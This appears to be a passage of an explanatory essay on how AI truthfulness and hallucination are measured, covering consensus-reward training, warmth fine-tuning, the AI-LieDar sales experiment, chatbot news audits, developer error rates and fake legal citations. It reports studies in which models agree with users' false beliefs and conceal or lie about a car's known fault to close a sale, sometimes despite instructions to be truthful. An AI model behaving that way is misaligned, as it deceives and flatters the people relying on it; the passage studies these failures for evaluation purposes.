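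Taking more samples does not solve the problem. In the same work, raising the number of samples per question from 16 to 64 made training steadier, because chance had less influence on which answer was most common. But if the model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples only selects it more reliably.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding the majority answer only if its share is high and well ahead of the runner-up. This matters because the usual training method gives rare successes more weight. If a share f of the attempts match the majority answer, each of them gets a weight of

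√((1 − f)/f)

The weight is 3 when 10% of the attempts agree and about 0.33 when 90% do, so a weak and doubtful majority can have a large effect on the model. Ignoring weak majorities should prevent many of these errors, but not those the model makes confidently, such as common misconceptions, because they have a clear majority.

Using outside evidence is more promising. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to answers that a software tool has verified, which can correct the result when the majority answer is wrong. Such checks work better for arithmetic and programming than for history or medicine, where a tool usually has to find a trustworthy source first.

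The conflict here comes from the training reward, which measures agreement but not truth. Users have little reason to want a model to be more consistent when its answer is wrong.

### Training for warmth

Developers also train models to be friendly, and a friendly reply can leave out an unwelcome truth. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher further trained five models on conversations whose replies had been rewritten in a warmer style. They compared each retrained model with its original on questions about facts, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

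The warm versions made more errors. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, particularly when the user expressed sadness. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed largely the same, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the change.

Any further training can damage a model, so as a control, the researchers gave some of the same models the same kind of training on replies in a cold style. These versions were about as accurate as the originals, and sometimes more accurate. This is good evidence that the warm style caused the errors, rather than the further training itself.

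The experiment with warm and cold styles does not show that every warm model must be less truthful. People often soften or withhold the truth to protect someone's feelings, and a model may learn that habit along with the tone. A developer could test this by training a third version on warm replies that gently but clearly correct the user's mistakes. If that version were as accurate as the original, the conflict would come from the training examples rather than from warmth itself. The experiment did not produce a model that improved on both goals.

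A grieving person who asks whether an earlier hospital visit would have saved a relative may want comfort more than a probability, but if the same person asks about the dose of a medicine, they need the right number, whatever the tone. Evaluators should therefore test friendly models with emotional messages as well as plain questions, and score warmth and accuracy separately.

### Agents with a reason to mislead

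In some tasks, a false statement directly helps a model achieve its goal. *AI-LieDar* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) placed models in conversations with a simulated person and gave them aims that conflicted with telling the truth, such as selling a car with a known fault. Like MASK, it pressures models to mislead someone, but its conversations last several turns, and it also measures whether the models achieve their aims.

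Every model was truthful less than half the time. "Truthful" is stricter here than in the rest of this discussion, because concealing the fault or giving a vague answer also counts against the model. A seller that avoided the subject would count as untruthful without stating a falsehood, so the result is not a rate of outright lies. Like a MASK score, it also does not estimate how often models mislead people in ordinary use.

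Su and colleagues then changed the instructions. The models became more truthful when told to be truthful and less truthful when told to deceive, but they sometimes lied even when told to be truthful. A model's behavior in such a role therefore depends partly on whoever writes its instructions, but the lies it tells despite instructions to be truthful are a fault in the model.

The conflict is between the seller, who wants a sale, and the buyer, who wants to know about the fault. A score for completed sales reflects only the seller's interest, and a score for truthfulness mainly the buyer's. More knowledge or better calibration would not help, because the model already has the information about the fault. A business could bring the two aims closer together by counting a sale as successful only if the buyer knew about the fault and still accepted the price. Some sales would then fall through,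 which would be the right result for the buyer.

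## Observing systems in use

In experiments, researchers choose the questions and often pick hard ones. To learn how a system behaves in ordinary use, they have to study the products people use, with their search tools, hidden instructions and frequent updates. They can put everyday questions to public chatbots, sample real conversations, collect reports of failures or ask users about their experience. Only some of these methods produce an error rate, which requires counting all the answers as well as the wrong ones.

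### The same questions every day

In autumn 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a benchmark of public chatbots. Staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The work began in mid-July and covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results.

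Full Fact scores five criteria separately:

- *Factuality* is whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- *Transparency* covers sources, expressions of uncertainty and the line between fact and opinion.
- *Timeliness* is whether the information is current, and whether the model recognises when it may not be.
- *Consistency* is giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is reworded.
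- *Civic responsibility* covers balance on democratic questions and not amplifying misinformation.

One question was when England last won a major football trophy. Several chatbots correctly answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but on other days they answered 2022. The women had also won in 2022, so that answer was outdated. The models may have searched the web on some days and relied on their training data on others.

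Asking again would expose that error, but it might not expose an outdated figure that a model has learned well. When Full Fact asked how much money asylum seekers receive, several chatbots gave a weekly rate of £8.86, although the rate rose to £9.95 in June 2025. Gemini and Claude presented the old rate as current in some of their answers. Several models also gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. A user in Scotland could get such an answer every day with no sign that it applied only in England.

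Consistency is harder to judge over time than within an afternoon, because some answers ought to change. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as British prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. A model that named Starmer every day would have been consistent, but wrong once Burnham took over. Annotators have to know the right answer for each date before they can tell a harmful change from a necessary one.

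Some errors came from calculation. On 4 August, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of people who had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included the arrivals of 1 August. Checking only that the two source figures were genuine would have missed this error.

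Full Fact found many of the answers accurate, and no model repeated the main misinformation about the more sensitive civic questions. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, was more concerned that the answers sounded equally confident whether they were right, outdated or about something that had not yet happened. This is a reliability problem in the sense that failures are hard to predict, because users cannot tell from the tone which answers to check.

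Repeating the questions daily provides good evidence about consistency but adds little breadth. Five chatbots answering 22 questions for 70 days would produce 7,700 answers, all about the same 22 subjects. Full Fact chose those subjects, many of them British, for their public importance. Even with perfect annotation, the results would not show how often chatbots are wrong in general.

### News answers graded by journalists

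The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran a broader study of chatbots' answers about the news in 2025. According to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions in 14 languages, then graded more than 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers.

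The 45% covers answers with any significant issue, so it is not a hallucination rate. Problems with sources affected 31% of all answers, factual inaccuracy 20% and missing context 14%. These figures add up to more than 45% because some answers had several problems. Fewer than half of the answers with a significant issue contained a significant factual error. An answer could be entirely true and still fail because it attributed a statement to the wrong source.

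The grading scale came from an earlier BBC study. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* reports that in December 2024, 45 BBC journalists rated answers to 100 news questions on seven criteria, including accuracy, attribution, impartiality, context and the handling of BBC material. They used their judgment to grade each answer from "no issues" to "significant issues", and found significant issues in 51% of the answers. The fall to 45% in the later study is poor evidence of progress, because that study used different questions and many more graders and languages.

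Journalists are well placed to check answers about their own reporting. But they also have a stake in the results, since chatbots use broadcasters' work and compete with them for readers. Blind grading would have helped, with some human-written answers mixed in to measure how strict the graders normally are.

In May 2026, the start-up Forum AI published a similar study. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and for Grok the figure was almost 52%. Forum AI also claimed that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. As in the broadcasters' study, this broader figure is far higher than the one for factual errors, and the two are easy to confuse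 in a headline.

Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, which it had built with advice from experts on foreign affairs and geopolitics. Its study depends on a grader that outsiders can't easily examine, and Anthropic asked to see the underlying data in response. Forum AI also reported that the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden errors. This resembles what Steyvers and colleagues found in their experiment about the effect of long explanations on readers' confidence.

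An average over many languages can also hide large differences between them. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) audited six chatbots on news from six regional BBC services and found they did worse on questions in Hindi. Only one of the six services publishes in English, yet nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, with English Wikipedia first. A chatbot that answers a question about Indian news from an English-language page may give a different figure from the local report.

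### Error rates on real conversations

Only the developers can see what most people ask. A developer can estimate how often its model makes mistakes in real use as follows:

1. It takes a sample of users' prompts, or prompts that represent them, and removes personal details.
2. The model under test answers the prompts.
3. A grading model with web access picks out the factual claims and marks each as correct, a minor error or a major error.
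4. People check some of the verdicts.

OpenAI used a method of this kind in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5. (A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks.) The models could browse the web, and the results were:

| Model | Claims with a minor or major error | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% |
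| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% |

The two columns have different denominators and count different errors. An answer with ten claims, each with an independent 4.5% chance of being wrong, would have a 37% chance of containing at least one error. The 4.8% in the last row is far lower, so most errors must have been minor or concentrated in a few answers, or the answers must have made few claims. The second column is more useful to a reader who wants to know whether an answer is safe to use, provided they agree with OpenAI about what counts as a major error.

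People who checked the grader's verdicts agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find errors the people had missed. The absolute percentages are uncertain with this much disagreement, though OpenAI may well be right. The comparison between models is more trustworthy if the grader was equally strict with all of them. The results are more than a year old, and OpenAI has since replaced these models.

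Testing a new model on old user prompts can miss errors that build up over several turns, because nobody knows what the user would have asked next. Still, questions drawn from real use give a much better idea of ordinary error rates than a test such as HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues deliberately made difficult.

Developers also publish figures based on prompts that researchers wrote for tests, rather than on user traffic. These include OpenAI's hallucination rates on LongFact and FActScore and Anthropic's honesty scores on MASK. Neither set of figures shows what share of the answers a typical user gets is false, and the two sets cannot be compared with each other.

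In all these cases, the developers measured their own systems. They chose the sample, the grader and the results to publish, and outsiders cannot repeat a measurement on private conversations. The figures still count as evidence, since a developer needs accurate ones for its own work. But a developer could run several versions of a test and publish the most favourable result without stating anything false. An outside auditor with access to the sample could rule this out.

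### Invented citations in court

Courts produce some of the best-documented cases of harm from hallucinations, because judges check citations and record what went wrong. In 2023, a Manhattan judge penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, has since collected court decisions about filings with AI-generated errors, mostly false citations. It listed 1,455 cases in May 2026. After an update on 10 October, it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026).

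The total depends on what the compiler includes. Charlotin leaves out false citations that did not come from AI, and describes the list as a work in progress. It is also crowd-sourced, as the news site Zeta points out, so a country where lawyers send him many reports will appear to have a larger problem. When Charlotin's list had 1,600 cases, 59 were British. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counts 100 British entries. Later cases may explain part of the difference, but Lee, a barrister, also includes suspected and disputed cases, and one judgment can appear as more than one entry.

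Neither list gives a rate. To calculate one, we would need the number of filings that lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, which nobody records. Suppose there were 50,000 such filings in one year and 200,000 in the next, and that the known cases rose from 500 to 1,000. The rate would have halved, from 1% to 0.5%, even though the count doubled. AI use is growing in some parts of the profession. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Those percentages don't show how many filings were prepared with AI.

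The list also contains fewer cases than have actually occurred, because a false citation reaches it only if someone notices it, a court mentions it in a decision and a contributor reports the decision. An invented case is fairly easy to notice because a search does not find it, but a real case that does not support the argument takes longer to detect. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Misrepresented cases may be a larger share of the errors that no one has found.

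Trends in the count are also hard to interpret. Legal Reader describes the problem as accelerating because the database had 574 US cases for the first half of 2026 and 526 for the whole of 2025. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the worldwide number fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. Both accounts can be right if the first quarter was unusually busy. The fall could mean that lawyers check more carefully or that models invent fewer cases. It could also mean that judges no longer write about a familiar error, or that contributors have not yet reported recent decisions.

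People without a lawyer account for 64% of Lee's entries, and lawyers or their firms for 18%. Lee warns that these figures do not establish comparative rates of error, so they don't show that lawyers are more careful. Comparing the rates would require knowing how many people in each group used AI. The entries also reflect failures by people as well as models, so if every user checked every citation, the count would fall to zero even if the models were no more truthful.

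Tests can measure how often AI tools make errors, which court records can't. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools with access to a database of sources still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those rates apply to the researchers' questions. The share of filings that contain an invented case may differ, because lawyers ask other questions and correct some of the answers before filing. Court records show that some of the remaining errors reach judges, which no laboratory test could establish.

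### What users report

Surveys reach people whose problems never come before a court. In a study of more than 80,000 people that Huang and colleagues published for Anthropic in 2026, participants cited unreliability more than any other concern. This is good evidence that reliability matters to users, but it does not show how often the systems fail, because a person can worry about errors after one bad experience or after reading about someone else's.

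People also cannot report errors they do not notice. Suppose one model makes 100 false statements and its users notice 50, while another makes 150 and its users notice 30. The second model would draw fewer complaints although it is less truthful. A developer who relied on complaints might therefore prefer a model whose false statements are more convincing.

Someone who calls a chatbot unreliable may mean any of several faults in its answers, or only that the service was down. A survey could separate these by asking people about a particular recent answer and then having someone check that answer against sources. This would cost far more than a questionnaire alone, but it would show how many errors people miss as well as how much they worry about errors.

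### The accuracy paradox

In *Beyond accuracy*, a legal working paper unrelated to the medical study of the same name, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue that regulators should not make reducing error their main target. They point out that both developers and the British and EU data protection authorities present accuracy as the main remedy for hallucinations. Their "accuracy paradox" is that the more a system resembles a factual authority, the more readily people accept whatever it states and the less they check.

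A regulator who looks only at accuracy could also overlook harms that involve no false statement. A chatbot can manipulate a user with true but selective information, or flatter someone into a bad decision. If millions of people get their answers from a few accurate systems, they may encounter a narrower range of views and lose the habit of working things out for themselves. Li and colleagues want regulators to consider accuracy alongside expressions of uncertainty, diversity of sources, transparency and users' ability to form their own views.

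The studies of news answers give this argument some support. In the broadcasters' study, problems with sources were more common than factual errors, so a rule about accuracy alone would have missed many faults journalists considered significant. Full Fact's complaint about a uniformly confident tone also fits the claim about undue trust.

The part of the argument about trust is weaker, because greater accuracy has to reduce checking a great deal before people are worse off. The following numbers are invented:

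| Answers with an error | Errors that users catch | Uncaught errors per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 10 |
| 20% | 90% | 2 |
| 5% | None | 5 |

When a system's error rate falls from 20% to 5%, users who stop checking are worse off only if they used to catch more than three-quarters of the errors. Lawyers who look up every citation might catch that many. Most people probably don't, given that participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments could barely tell right answers from wrong ones without looking them up. This calculation assumes that errors stay equally harmful. If people trust an accurate system with more serious decisions, each remaining error could do more damage, but so far there is little direct evidence on how large this effect is.

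The paradox also comes partly from a broad definition of hallucination. Li and colleagues include oversimplified, sycophantic and biased output as well as fabrication. Accuracy cannot prevent every hallucination under that definition, but neither could any other single measure. Several of their examples of harm are plain falsehoods. ChatGPT told a Norwegian user that he had murdered his children, and Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. A more accurate system would have prevented both errors.

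A regulator would also struggle to prove that a chatbot had weakened someone's independence of mind, a practical objection similar to the one Evans and colleagues made to a standard of honesty. Some alternatives are easier to enforce than others. A regulator could test whether a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, or whether its sources support its claims. Both tests would address undue trust more directly than a higher accuracy score.
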